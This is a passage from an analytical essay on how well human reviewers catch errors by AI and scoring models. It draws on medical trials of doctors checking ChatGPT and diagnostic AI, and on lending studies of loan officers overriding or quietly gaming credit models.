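Others doubt that such supports are necessary, and expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise, whereas a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Some also expect better-aligned models to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that training on human approval can't fix the problem if the people approving have stopped checking.

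In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation, arguing that a solution can enlarge the problem it was meant to reduce. A support such as a question that appears before every large payment could easily end up like the operator's log, with the accountant typing an answer she hasn't thought about.

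### Three replies

Defenders of individual review can say that a poor check is often better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and the state began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't answer. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

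The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much the reviewers contributed. Of 100 automated accusations, 93 were false and 7 true. If reviewers had started with the same mix and kept all 7 true accusations, they would have had to reject about 94% of the false ones to reduce the false share to 44%. That catch rate would be remarkable, so the reviewed cases probably differed from the start. Even with a reviewer's agreement, more than four in ten of the people accused were innocent, which is close to what Green would predict.

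Green himself cites a better example for the defenders. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff overrode many of them. They could check the scores against what the caller had told them, which suggests that people's ability to oversee an algorithm depends a good deal on what else they know about the case. The example counts against any claim that human review never works, but Green's proposal would let an agency keep reviewers like these if it could show evidence that they are effective.

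The second reply is that institutions fail too, sometimes worse than the people they employ. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated flight-control system malfunctioned. Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials didn't explain it properly. A company could deceive any approval process that relies on its own evidence in the same way. Green's public review would give outsiders a chance to find gaps in that evidence, but few members of the public have the time or training to examine a technical justification closely.

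Approval before adoption can also go out of date. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (*LAAF*, 2026) note that providers and users of language models keep changing them after release, so the system running next week may not be the one a regulator inspected. An institution would have to repeat its tests after major changes, and might well be tempted to skip the retesting.

The last reply is that good evidence about a system as a whole doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused, a problem that also arises with Huq's well-calibrated machine. But an agency could accept Green's whole proposal and still let the applicant appeal to a person with the power to change the decision.

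### What would settle the dispute

Green calls it an open empirical question whether better design could make human oversight work, and there is still little evidence either way. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the mechanisms without measuring them. Many papers didn't say who should review a decision, what evidence they should use, or what authority they should have to overrule it.

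A lender could test the supports that Mitchell and colleagues propose by randomly assigning some officers to work with them and others to review files as they do now. It would add invented applications with known errors to both groups' queues. To tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 100 planted errors in each group. With five officers per group, each receiving one planted file a day, that would take about a month, or somewhat longer because each officer tends to repeat the same mistakes.

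Planted errors can also mislead. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The lender should therefore count wrong overrides as well as caught errors. If its model is wrong 1% of the time, one planted error a day would more than quadruple the number of errors an officer meets, which might make him more watchful than he is in ordinary work. The lender could plant fewer errors and run the trial for longer. It should run a longer trial anyway, because skills fade over months and a good result in the first few weeks may reflect only novelty.

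With a third group, the trial could properly test Green's position. For that group, the lender would spend the same money on checking the model itself, by reading random files and correcting the faults it found. After a year, it would compare the wrong decisions remaining in each group. If the supported officers left the fewest, better-designed review would be justified. If their catch rate fell back to that of the officers without support, or if repairing the model prevented more harm for the same money, the lender should stop relying on individual review to catch errors.

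Testing Green's claim that human oversight legitimises flawed systems would require a different experiment. Researchers could describe a system with a known error rate to public officials and ask whether they would approve it. The researchers would tell half of the officials that a person will review every decision, but give them no evidence that the review works. If that promise alone made officials much more willing to approve the system, Green's second objection would hold even in agencies with careful reviewers.

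## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations? Evidence from medicine

A hard gate protects a patient from a wrong AI recommendation only if the doctor who must approve it notices the error. Much of the disagreement between the four positions therefore depends on what share of errors doctors catch. Supporters of hard gates have a strong case in medicine if doctors catch most of them, but if doctors catch few, supporters of autonomy can argue that patients would lose little without the approval step.

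Official advice mostly assumes that doctors will catch errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that this relies on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always. Researchers have begun to test whether doctors catch errors by giving them advice the researchers know is wrong.

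### Good and bad advice from ChatGPT

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

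Physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from. They marked the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fits the data reasonably well) of 8.3 to 19.7.

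These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If those physicians did as well on the good half as the first group did, they scored about 62% on the other half, 23 points lower. The drop could be larger among those who read the bad advice, because some physicians may not have seen it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

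Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this result shows the effect of bad information rather than automation bias. A doctor who receives another patient's blood test by mistake will also make a worse diagnosis, but not because of a bias towards laboratories. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to show that physicians accept an error more readily from a machine than from a colleague or a textbook. The Lahore trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, and none that worked without advice.

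The objection seems right, and it affects which remedy to choose. If doctors trust machines too much, a hospital might try warning them about AI, although everyone in this trial had already had 20 hours of training. If plausible but false information misleads doctors whatever its source, they need something independent to check it against. The objection is less useful for defending hard gates, because the patient gets the wrong treatment either way.

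### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 physicians, again trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three AI models from different families.

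The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the cues probably helped, but the benefit could be small. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The overall score also doesn't show whether the cues led anyone to reject sound advice.

The researchers call this a nudge, meaning a small change in how a choice is presented. But the traffic light also gave physicians new information, because it reflected three other models' assessments of the recommendation. That fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu quite well.

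This check may work less well in a hospital. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and the three other models, which hadn't made those errors, were in a good position to spot them. If ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on much the same text may make the same one and show a green light. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with unplanted errors.

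### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A reviewer may also face a system that used to work well but has since developed a fault. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 48 participants in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

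In fact, the researchers had arranged for its advice to get steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, which should have been another sign that something was wrong.

Participants were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings and 58% of the time on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer meant overruling the AI, which makes 58% the catch rate. That is higher than the imaginary loan officer's 40%, but he had to find errors among many sound decisions, while guessing at random would have scored 50% here.

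Few participants realised that the system had broken. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed this. Many had overruled the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was faulty, so a hospital that relied on them to report a malfunction might have waited a long time.

The hospital could have found the fault by tracking how often participants overrode the AI. Given how often they and the AI were right, participants must have overridden the AI between 9% and 29% of the time on the first ten recordings. On the last ten, they overrode it 58% of the time. The override rate across all 48 people at least doubled, even though hardly any of them noticed the problem individually. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers, with tools that track results over many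 patients, may be better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor under time pressure.

The experiment also tested having reviewers judge first as a remedy for anchoring. Half the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, this group caught fewer errors on the last ten recordings, 52% compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first.

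The people who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning when they listened without the AI's help. Once the AI began to fail, their unaided first answers were better than their final ones, because they often gave up a correct diagnosis.

Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that, as the AI's advice got worse, these participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposed to be 96% accurate may well conclude that they are mishearing. If so, telling reviewers how accurate a system was in testing can backfire when the system later breaks. The accuracy cue in the second Lahore trial carries the same risk, because a benchmark score measures the model's performance before anything went wrong.

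The setting was artificial. A doctor on a ward can talk to the patient, take a pulse and order an ultrasound scan. Real systems also rarely go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. Everyone heard the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. With 24 people in each group, it is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

### Whose opinion should come first

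Another trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with an AI that was working normally. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. In an earlier trial on the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had hardly improved doctors' scores (76%, against 74% without it), although the model scored 92% by itself (reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning). Everett and colleagues suspected that this was because of how the doctors and the model worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to set its own diagnoses beside the physician's, show where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each one.

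Physicians averaged 75% with conventional references, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16.

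Part of the reason may be that the physicians' answers influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the AI the patient's details but withhold the physician's conclusion until the AI has answered.

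The AI averaged 87% on its own, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. Doctors who defer to advice that good will usually score well, so this trial favours whichever order makes them defer more. It can't show which order protects patients when the advice is wrong.

In a third study, Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. In contrast to the first two studies, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Xu's university department, Columbia DBMI. Medical students were more easily led, and members of the public became about 21% less accurate when a wrong answer came with a fluent explanation. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before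 forming their own judgment deferred to it more, which the remedy for anchoring is meant to prevent.

These results may differ because a first opinion protects doctors only when they are confident enough to stand by it. Primary care physicians see rashes every week, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment rated their own listening skill at 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half had no professional experience. However, Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, so this explanation remains a guess. For now, a hospital can't assume that having doctors form an opinion before seeing the AI's will raise its catch rate, and would have to test the effect on its own staff.

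### One reader or two for a mammogram

All of these experiments used written or recorded cases. The best evidence from real patients comes from Swedish breast screening, where researchers asked how much human review a good system still needs. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

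In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same kind of software. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. The routing is the one described in the case for soft gates, except that at least one radiologist read every examination before the result went out.

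Two readings for each of 100 women make 200 readings. If ten of the women score 10 and only they get a second reading, the AI arrangement needs 110 readings, or 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction.

A cheaper method is no use if it misses cancers, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

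| Result | AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between 1.55 and 1.76, but it could easily be due to chance. The trial's purpose was to establish that AI support was not much worse, which the researchers defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed, though not by much. The AI group also had fewer invasive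 interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and treating those earlier could save lives. Others might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

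MASAI is nevertheless strong evidence that a screening programme can reduce review. For most women, one radiologist with AI did about as well as two without it, or better. The finding applies to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

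The trial doesn't show that a programme can remove the last radiologist, because a human read every examination in both groups. Gommers says that it doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI. The Norwegian study gives some idea of what the single readers may contribute. The software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that Norway's programme had found at screening. The other 13% scored between 1 and 9, and the programme would have missed those cancers if nobody had read the examinations.

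A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the same cancers, so the share left for readers to catch is shrinking. A programme could also drop the reader only for the lowest scores, where cancers are presumably rarest. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed. The software and the radiologists overlook different cancers, which is a good reason to use both. To justify removing the reader for any group of women, researchers would need a trial in which the AI cleared some of them alone.

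### Whether the skill lasts

A catch rate can also change after the trial ends. Bainbridge predicted that people who work with automation lose the skill they need to check it, and the best-known test of this comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark likely growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

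Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards the clinics used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the tool was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

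A fall of six points in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study doesn't establish that. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the tool. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Age and sex both affect how common adenomas are, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for them. They couldn't adjust for every difference, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

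The clinics also seem to have been much busier. The doctors carried out at least 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per patient hardly changed.

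A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this was no better or worse than at the start.

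The Norwegian results make a large, rapid loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely. They don't rule it out, because Pedersen and colleagues used a different AI system and measure, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither study followed doctors for the years over which a skill might fade. Both studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is related to noticing what an AI has missed but isn't the same task.

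### Which studies yield a catch rate

Few of these studies supply a catch rate or a wrong-override rate. The heart-sound experiment comes closest to supplying both. Its wrong-override rate has to be inferred from the first ten recordings, where the AI was wrong on 10% and the participants on 18.6%. With c for the catch rate and w for the wrong-override rate, as before:

0.186 = 0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × w

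If participants caught none of the AI's errors in that block, w was about 10%; if they caught all of them, it was about 21%; and if they caught 58%, as they did at the end, it was about 16%. At 58% and 16%, out of 100 recordings they would have fixed about six of the AI's ten errors and made about 14 of its 90 correct answers wrong. Review by these participants would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

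Sánchez describes a mammogram experiment in which the AI's suggestion was sometimes wrong. On those images, the least experienced readers still gave the right answer 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that in a much older mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues (2004), experienced readers failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases, so they caught 52% to 67%.

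| Study | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | 58% | About 10% to 21% | Two possible answers, and a block in which the AI was always wrong |
| Mammogram experiment described by Sánchez | 20% to 46% | Not from these figures | Results for cases with wrong advice |
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 52% to 67% | Not from these figures | Results for cases with wrong advice |
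| Both Lahore trials | No | No | Scores combine several parts of each answer |
| Everett and colleagues | No | No | No planted errors |
| Gommers and colleagues, MASAI | No | No | Compares two ways of screening, not radiologists' responses to the AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | No | No | Measure detection, not corrections of wrong advice |

Even the separate score for the top diagnosis in the first Lahore trial doesn't show how often physicians caught ChatGPT's errors. MedPath, which carries the trial's registration, lists 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative. So a physician who rejected ChatGPT's error and chose a reasonable alternative would get half marks, the same as one who found no error but started with a reasonable alternative. Everett and colleagues did count changes. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose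 in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after physicians consulted the AI. But these were changes to the physicians' own answers, so they measure how well the AI corrected the physicians.

The range of 20% to 67% is too wide to use for planning, and it mixes students with specialists and old software with new. It is still evidence against assuming that a doctor's approval will stop nearly every wrong recommendation. Existing data could give better figures. Schlicker and colleagues have published their full data, so anyone can replace the inferred wrong-override rate with an exact one. Qazi and colleagues promise to release the data from their second trial when a journal publishes the trial. A case-by-case count could then show how often physicians rejected the planted errors and how often they rejected good advice.

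## Do overrides improve on the model? Evidence from lending

Lending can show whether people's overrides improve on a model, but only for the loans a lender makes. A doctor who overrules an AI may never learn which of them was right, whereas a lender usually finds out in time whether a borrower repays. When a loan officer approves an application the model refused, repayment shows that the officer was right. But when the officer refuses one the model approved, the lender can't learn whether the borrower would have repaid.

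### The borrowers who never got a loan

Missing outcomes can make an officer look useful when he is losing the lender money. Suppose a model approves 1,000 loans, of which 50 would default, and an officer refuses 200, including 15 of the 50. The lender makes the remaining 800 loans and 35 default, so its default rate falls from 5% to 4.4%. At the earlier figures of $5,000 for a bad loan and $500 for a lost good one, the officer has saved the lender $75,000 and cost it $92,500. The lender can see that its default rate fell, but not that 185 of the borrowers he refused would have repaid.

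A lender can estimate how many of the applicants the officer vetoes would repay by ignoring one in ten of his vetoes, chosen at random. To test his decisions to approve applicants the model refused, it could also approve a random sample of the model's refusals and compare the default rates of the two groups. If 15% of the random sample defaulted and only 8% of his group did, he was picking the better risks. But at a 15% default rate, each extra loan loses $325 on average, so a sample of 200 would cost $65,000 and still leave the true rate uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

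Researchers have mostly used cheaper methods, such as comparing whole portfolios or following loans that a model had at first refused.

### Suppliers who could move the credit limit

The most direct test of discretion is an experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019, *Machine + Man*). All subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scores customers on how likely they are to pay on time and recommends a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. These suppliers were instructed to use it for their "expertise and private information".

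Before the experiment, suppliers in both groups were already departing from the model, lending amounts that differed from its recommended limit by about 51% on average. That gap then grew by about 18 percentage points more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and their total lending hardly changed. They departed furthest from the model for private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data, and for firms that many suppliers were competing to serve.

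Most of these decisions were about how much to lend, which reduces the problem of unseen outcomes. A customer whose credit limit fell from $10,000 to $6,000 still had bills to pay, and the researchers could see whether it paid them. They had to infer outright refusals, so they assumed the supplier had turned down any customer that disappeared from the records. Including these cases didn't change the results much.

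Over the next two months, defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider. "Default" here means only that a bill was up to 30 days overdue. The improvement came mainly from private firms without social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media, and it made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers.

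Those suppliers may have had good reason to depart from the model, which predicts only whether a customer will pay on time. A supplier may accept slow payment to win a sale, and orders rose 68% more in the group with the slider. But Costello and colleagues couldn't break the orders down by customer, so they couldn't show that the riskier credit had brought in the extra orders. They also hadn't registered in advance which types of customer they would compare, although an automated search for the groups with the largest adjustments picked out similar types.

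### Car loans decided by staff or by machine

The evidence from car lending favours automated underwriting over human underwriting. One of the ten largest American car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to one or the other, which produced about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often than the human underwriters' loans.

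In absolute terms, the underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, although their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. Jansen and colleagues found nearly the same profit gap, 2.8 points, when they counted only completed loans.

The published figures are for profit per loan, which a machine can raise by refusing borderline applicants who would still have made the lender a little money. Comparing total profit per application would account for refusals. Random assignment gives both sides the same mix of applicants, so nobody would need to know what the refused applicants would have done. Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that ideal data would include the rejected applicants. The study is therefore strong evidence that the machine made better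 loans, but weaker evidence that it earned the lender more in total.

The underwriters did about as well as the model on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This counts against the idea of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to people. The way the lender paid the underwriters may partly explain the gap. According to Indarte, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed.

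That pay seems to have affected lending near one of the lender's limits. High-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate if their loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders, and a risky loan was easier to win if it was just under the limit. The loans they approved clustered there, and the borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to their income and more past bankruptcies. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' poor results on them would reflect their incentives more than their ability.

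### Changing the inputs until the score passes

Forbidding overrides doesn't always prevent them. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. A model rated each application from 1 (best) to 24, and the system rejected any rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the information they had entered and ask for a new rating.

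On 4 May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11, so the system refused. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. He then apparently had second thoughts, turned the loan down himself and corrected the debts to €19,000. The application failed again. He changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

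Changing an input in this way is a hidden override. The log of an open override shows both the model's answer and the officer's, so the bank can later check which was right. When an officer changes an input instead, the log shows only the model's approval. The bank's recorded override rate stays at zero however often officers do this, and any default counts against the model. If the bank retrains the model on those records, the model will also learn to overestimate the risk of customers with €10,000 of debt. Formally, the officers had less power than the lender in the SCHUFA case, but in practice they decided many of the borderline loans.

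Some changes are honest, such as when an officer corrects a mistyped figure. But honest corrections should lower ratings about as often as they raise them, and the changes here did not follow that pattern. Between the first attempt and the last, applications that had passed first time improved by an average of 0.02 rating steps, while those that had failed improved by 0.61. When the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the extra attempts shifted to the new cut-off.

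The officers' changes also produced repayment records for people the model had first refused, which lenders rarely have. Among loans whose final rating just met the cut-off of 11, the one-year default rate was 7.8% when the officer had made one or two attempts and 10.1% when there had been more. The difference was not significant in rating classes away from the cut-off. The first rating predicted default, and the later improvement added no useful information. Defaults were more common when officers made their changes quickly and when they reduced the applicant's recorded debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out.

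The officers' pay gave them a reason to do this. They could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. The 2020 version of Berg and colleagues' paper, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, a large bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) reports that these officers made 31% more loans and that the likelihood of default rose by 28%.

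A lender can look for hidden overrides if it keeps every attempt. This bank's official systems kept only the last one. The researchers found the earlier attempts in a single risk-management system that most officers didn't know was recording them.

### Scores for a credit committee

Reviewers can also make an initial judgment before they see the score. BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, used to have committees decide on loans without credit scores. Each committee included the officer who had visited the business and might, for example, have counted the tables a restaurant served at lunch to estimate its sales. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly assigned about 1,400 applications in eight branches to three procedures. The same committees decided some applications without a score, saw the score first for others, and for the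 rest had to record a provisional decision before seeing the score.

Without a score, committees failed to decide on 11% of applications, and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. Scores cut these failures by about 42%. The committees also spent 16% longer on applications that came with a score, so they weren't using the score to avoid thinking.

When committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, about three-quarters of the improvement was already present in that decision, and they almost never changed it afterwards. The score used only information already in the file. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that it worked mainly by giving members more reason to use what they knew, since everyone in the room would soon see an independent figure. By contrast, the German doctors who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's advice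 often abandoned correct answers after seeing it. The committees may have held firm because one of their members had visited the business, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Committees refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, so refusals were not a major obstacle here. The officers had already screened out weak applicants during their visits, and the bank discarded those applicants' records. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower at the eight branches than at similar branches without scores, and returns were 1.5 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance. Committee members' bonuses rose with the number and size of loans, as at the European bank, but they also depended on repayment.

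### Racial gaps in mortgage decisions

Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. American mortgage lenders typically run each application through automated underwriting software from a government-related body such as Fannie Mae, but they can refuse a borrower the software would accept. The software is not allowed to use race. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records to find out how much of that gap came from the lenders' own decisions.

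They compared refusals among applicants with similar finances, because repayment rates would have been a poor test of discrimination. Suppose lenders refuse everyone with more than a 10% risk of default, regardless of race. If one group has more applicants at 9% and another has more at 2%, the first group's borrowers will default more often, even though every applicant faced the same standard.

After the researchers accounted for the software's recommendation, credit score, debts and other risks, lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

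Unequal treatment may not explain all of the remaining gap. The software also recommended approval less often for minority applicants who looked the same as White ones in the records. It had no data on race, so the difference must have come from something the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. The gap in refusals was also largest at the lenders that were strictest with White applicants, and close to zero at the most lenient. The researchers did find that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service, for example in closing loans on time.

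NBER's earlier *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* is less favourable to human lenders. It found that from 2009 to 2015, lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that some recent studies that found larger gaps didn't account for credit scores. Their evidence makes widespread racial bias in lenders' overrides look less likely than it once did, but it doesn't show that lenders would notice bias in the software. A European Commission experiment on lending and hiring tested that more directly.

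### What the officer knows and what he is paid for

These results look contradictory until one asks what the person knew and what he stood to gain.

An officer improves on the model only if he knows something that it doesn't. With a bad loan costing ten times what a good one earns, the lender should approve when the odds of default are below 0.1, which is a risk of about 9%. A new fact changes the odds like this:

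new odds = model's odds × (share of defaulters with the fact ÷ share of repayers with the fact)

Suppose the model gives the woman who missed three payments a 15% risk of default, or odds of 0.18. The officer then learns that she missed them because she was in hospital. Lending to her is justified only if that explanation is at least 1.8 times as common among people with her record who go on to repay as among those who default. If the model's estimate already took the hospital stay into account, the ratio would be 1 and the officer should not override the decision.

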